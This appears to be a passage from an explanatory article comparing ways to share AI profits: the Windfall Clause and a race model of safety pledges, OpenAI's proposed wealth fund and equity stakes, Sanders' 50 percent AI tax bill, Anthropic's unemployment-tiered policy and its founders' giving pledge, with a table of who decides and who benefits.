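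The winner gives away a fixed part of its prize, the pledge. Firms also have an opinion of the causes that receive it, which the model calls donation enmity. At 0, a firm likes a donation as much as winning the money itself, and at 1 it considers the donation as bad as a disaster. The clause changes the firms' behaviour by reducing their enmity:

effective enmity = enmity × (1 − pledge) ÷ (1 − pledge × donation enmity)

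If the pledge is 100 percent, effective enmity is zero, because every firm gets the same result whoever wins. No firm then has a reason to cut safety, so the risk of disaster disappears. Each firm has to decide whether that safety is worth the money it pledges.

Suppose firms are racing for a $1.2 trillion prize. They care only about money, and each would lose $500 billion in a disaster, whoever caused it. They decide whether to pledge the whole prize before they know how capable any of them is, but they will learn this during the race.

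| | Two firms, skill matters a lot | Five firms, skill matters less |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster without the clause | 31% | 76% |
| Each firm's expected result without the clause | Gain of $257 billion | Loss of $325 billion |
| Each firm's expected result with the clause | $0 | $0 |
| Do selfish firms sign? | No | Yes |

The five firms give up the entire prize because the race is so dangerous that they expect to lose money by running it. More generally, Bova, Müller and Harack find that firms accept a strong clause more readily when there are more competitors, enmity is higher, or skill matters less. Firms that value the good causes will also sign in safer races. Two firms with enmity of 0.5, and with skill as important as in the table's first column, will pledge everything if donation enmity is at most about 0.4.

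A clause can also work after the firms know who is ahead. If the leader would otherwise run a 40 percent risk of disaster and donation enmity is 0.5, a pledge of 57 percent is just large enough to make the leader take full precautions. The leader's expected result then rises from 0.60 to 0.71, on a scale where a safe win without any donation is worth 1. A leader that had already signed a stronger pledge would have preferred a smaller one, but it usually still does better with the strong clause than with none. Bova, Müller and Harack take this as a reason to expect firms to keep their promise during the race.

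The pledges that work in these examples are much larger than those in the sample schedule. Under that schedule, a firm with 2 percent of world output would give away only about a tenth of its profit. With two firms, enmity of 0.5 and donation enmity of 0.3, a pledge of that size cuts the chance of disaster from 23 percent to 21 percent. So the Windfall Clause as proposed in 2020 would mainly share out the profits, and it would be far harder to persuade investors to accept a version strong enough to change the race.

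The model also leaves out investment. Requiring a lab to give away its whole prize removes its reason to race recklessly, but also removes investors' reason to pay for its computers. The condition that everybody signs would be difficult to meet when several Chinese developers are only months behind, and a signatory could reasonably object to waiting for all of them.

### The plans of 2026

The 2020 report did not name any company that had signed the clause, although OpenAI helped fund the research. OpenAI and Anthropic published their own plans in 2026, which relied mainly on government action.

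OpenAI released a policy paper on 6 April that proposed a public wealth fund, as Bloomberg Government reported in *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). The fund would include every citizen, even people with no investments, according to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026) reports that OpenAI also suggested taxes on automated labour and on returns from AI. Altman now favours "universal basic compute", in which people receive access to AI instead of a fixed payment. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) presents its ideas as a way to start a discussion, so the company is not committed to carrying them out.

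OpenAI had privately discussed giving the American government between 1 and 5 percent of its shares for such a fund, and had been talking to White House officials for more than a year, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* that by July, Altman was suggesting that all the leading AI companies contribute 5 percent. OpenAI's own 5 percent would be worth $62.5 billion at its latest valuation.

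President Trump liked the general idea, and said in early June that the government might take stakes in AI companies, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Anthropic was not taking part in the proposed fund, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). A few days later, Trump predicted that "the public will become very rich" if the companies gave something back (Fortune, 2026). Vice President JD Vance preferred "pre-distribution", which means giving people a share of the assets, to handing out cash (Tom's Hardware, *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*).

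The most radical of these plans is from Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont. His bill of 18 June would impose a one-time 50 percent tax, payable in stock, on large AI companies. The tax would apply to those with more than $200 million in annual sales, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Companies with other businesses would have to separate them from their AI business. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares and could block decisions it thought would hurt the public.

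Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates that a 5 percent annual dividend would give each American more than $1,000. Altman's 5 percent stake in the same companies would give each about $100. Either dividend may be hard to finance at first. Anthropic and OpenAI still lose money, so the fund would have to sell shares or depend on the more profitable companies. Sanders also says that the companies, not the government, would bear any losses if their value fell. This is true in that the government wouldn't have paid for the shares, but the public fund's holdings would lose value like any other shareholder's.

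Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes responses to unemployment of roughly 5 percent, 10 percent and an unprecedented level. At 5 percent, it proposes letting more people have publicly supported savings accounts and letting those accounts hold stakes in AI companies. It considers new taxes, basic income, sovereign wealth funds and shared equity only at the unprecedented level. Amodei's own *Policy on the AI Exponential* says governments could pay for income support by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the tax on capital gains.

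### Amodei's argument and the founders' pledge

Amodei had already called for progressive taxation in an essay in January 2026, either general or aimed specifically at the very large profits he expects AI companies to make. According to Fortune (2026), he told the world's billionaires that if they don't support a good version of the tax, "they'll inevitably get a bad version designed by a mob". O'Keefe and colleagues had made much the same argument to companies. It is probably the best argument for getting rich people to agree to either plan, but it will persuade fewer of them if they expect to defeat the harsher alternative.

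Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their stakes. At the company's first-day closing price, that 80 percent would be worth roughly $129 billion. If Anthropic earned 1 percent of world output and paid all of it out, the founders would donate about $88 billion a year, eight times what the Windfall Clause would collect. At 2 percent, the clause would collect $251 billion a year, more than the $176 billion the founders would donate.

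The founders' pledge covers less than a tenth of Anthropic, and they choose the recipients. A personal pledge can also be hard to enforce. The Giving Pledge, in which billionaires promise to donate more than half of their wealth, isn't legally binding, though Founders Pledge, a similar scheme for entrepreneurs, is. Unlike a corporate clause, the founders' promise doesn't make Anthropic's shares less attractive to anyone else.

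### Who decides, who benefits and who slows down

| Plan | Who decides how to use the money | Does it bind? | Who benefits | Effect on the race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | A body named in the contract | Yes, if courts enforce it | Possibly the whole world | Small at the sample rates |
| Tax on capital or AI profits | The legislature | Yes, until a later one repeals it | Mostly the taxing country | Small, unless rates on windfalls are very high |
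| Donated stakes of 5% | The American government | Yes, once it owns the shares | Americans | Almost none |
| Sanders' fund | Congress and a commission | Yes, if the bill passes | Americans | Possibly large, through votes |
| Founders' pledge | The founders | Depends on its terms | Whoever they choose | Little |

A tax or clause that applies only to enormous profits makes caution more attractive to a lab's owners, because it reduces their gains from winning the race but not their losses from a disaster. If a public fund owns half of the lab, the private owners' gains and losses are both halved, so a gamble that was worthwhile before is still worthwhile. Sanders' fund could still slow a race because its commission would hold shares in all the large American labs. It would own half of whichever lab won, and it could vote for all of them to wait.

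But a government that owns AI shares also loses money when it restrains AI companies. A 5 percent fall in their value would cost Sanders' fund $350 billion, as much as a year of dividends. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that the labs may want a state stake as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit. OpenAI's offer fits this suspicion reasonably well, since a gift of 5 percent would be cheap if it discouraged even one costly rule. A small stake seems worst for safety, because the government would share in the profits without enough votes to control the pace of development.

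The plans also pay out under different conditions. If competition drove AI prices down to cost, many people could lose their jobs while no company earned a windfall. The Windfall Clause would then pay nothing, and a public fund would own shares that were worth much less. Anthropic's plan would still respond, because it depends on the unemployment rate, but the government would have to fund it by taxing something other than the labs' profits. If AI instead made one company enormously rich while most people kept their jobs, the clause would pay, but Anthropic's most ambitious measures would never begin. A general tax on capital would raise money in more of these situations than any of the other plans, including the one that Trammell and Patel predict, in which income flows to millions of owners and no single firm stands out.

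Nearly all of the plans from 2026 are American and would benefit Americans. The $251 billion from a company with 2 percent of world output would come to about $30 per person if it were divided equally among everyone in the world. That is much less than Sanders' $1,000, though O'Keefe and colleagues note that preventing malaria and treating intestinal worms appear to do more good per dollar than giving out cash. A country without a leading lab could tax its residents' purchases of AI, but its own companies and consumers would probably pay much of that tax.
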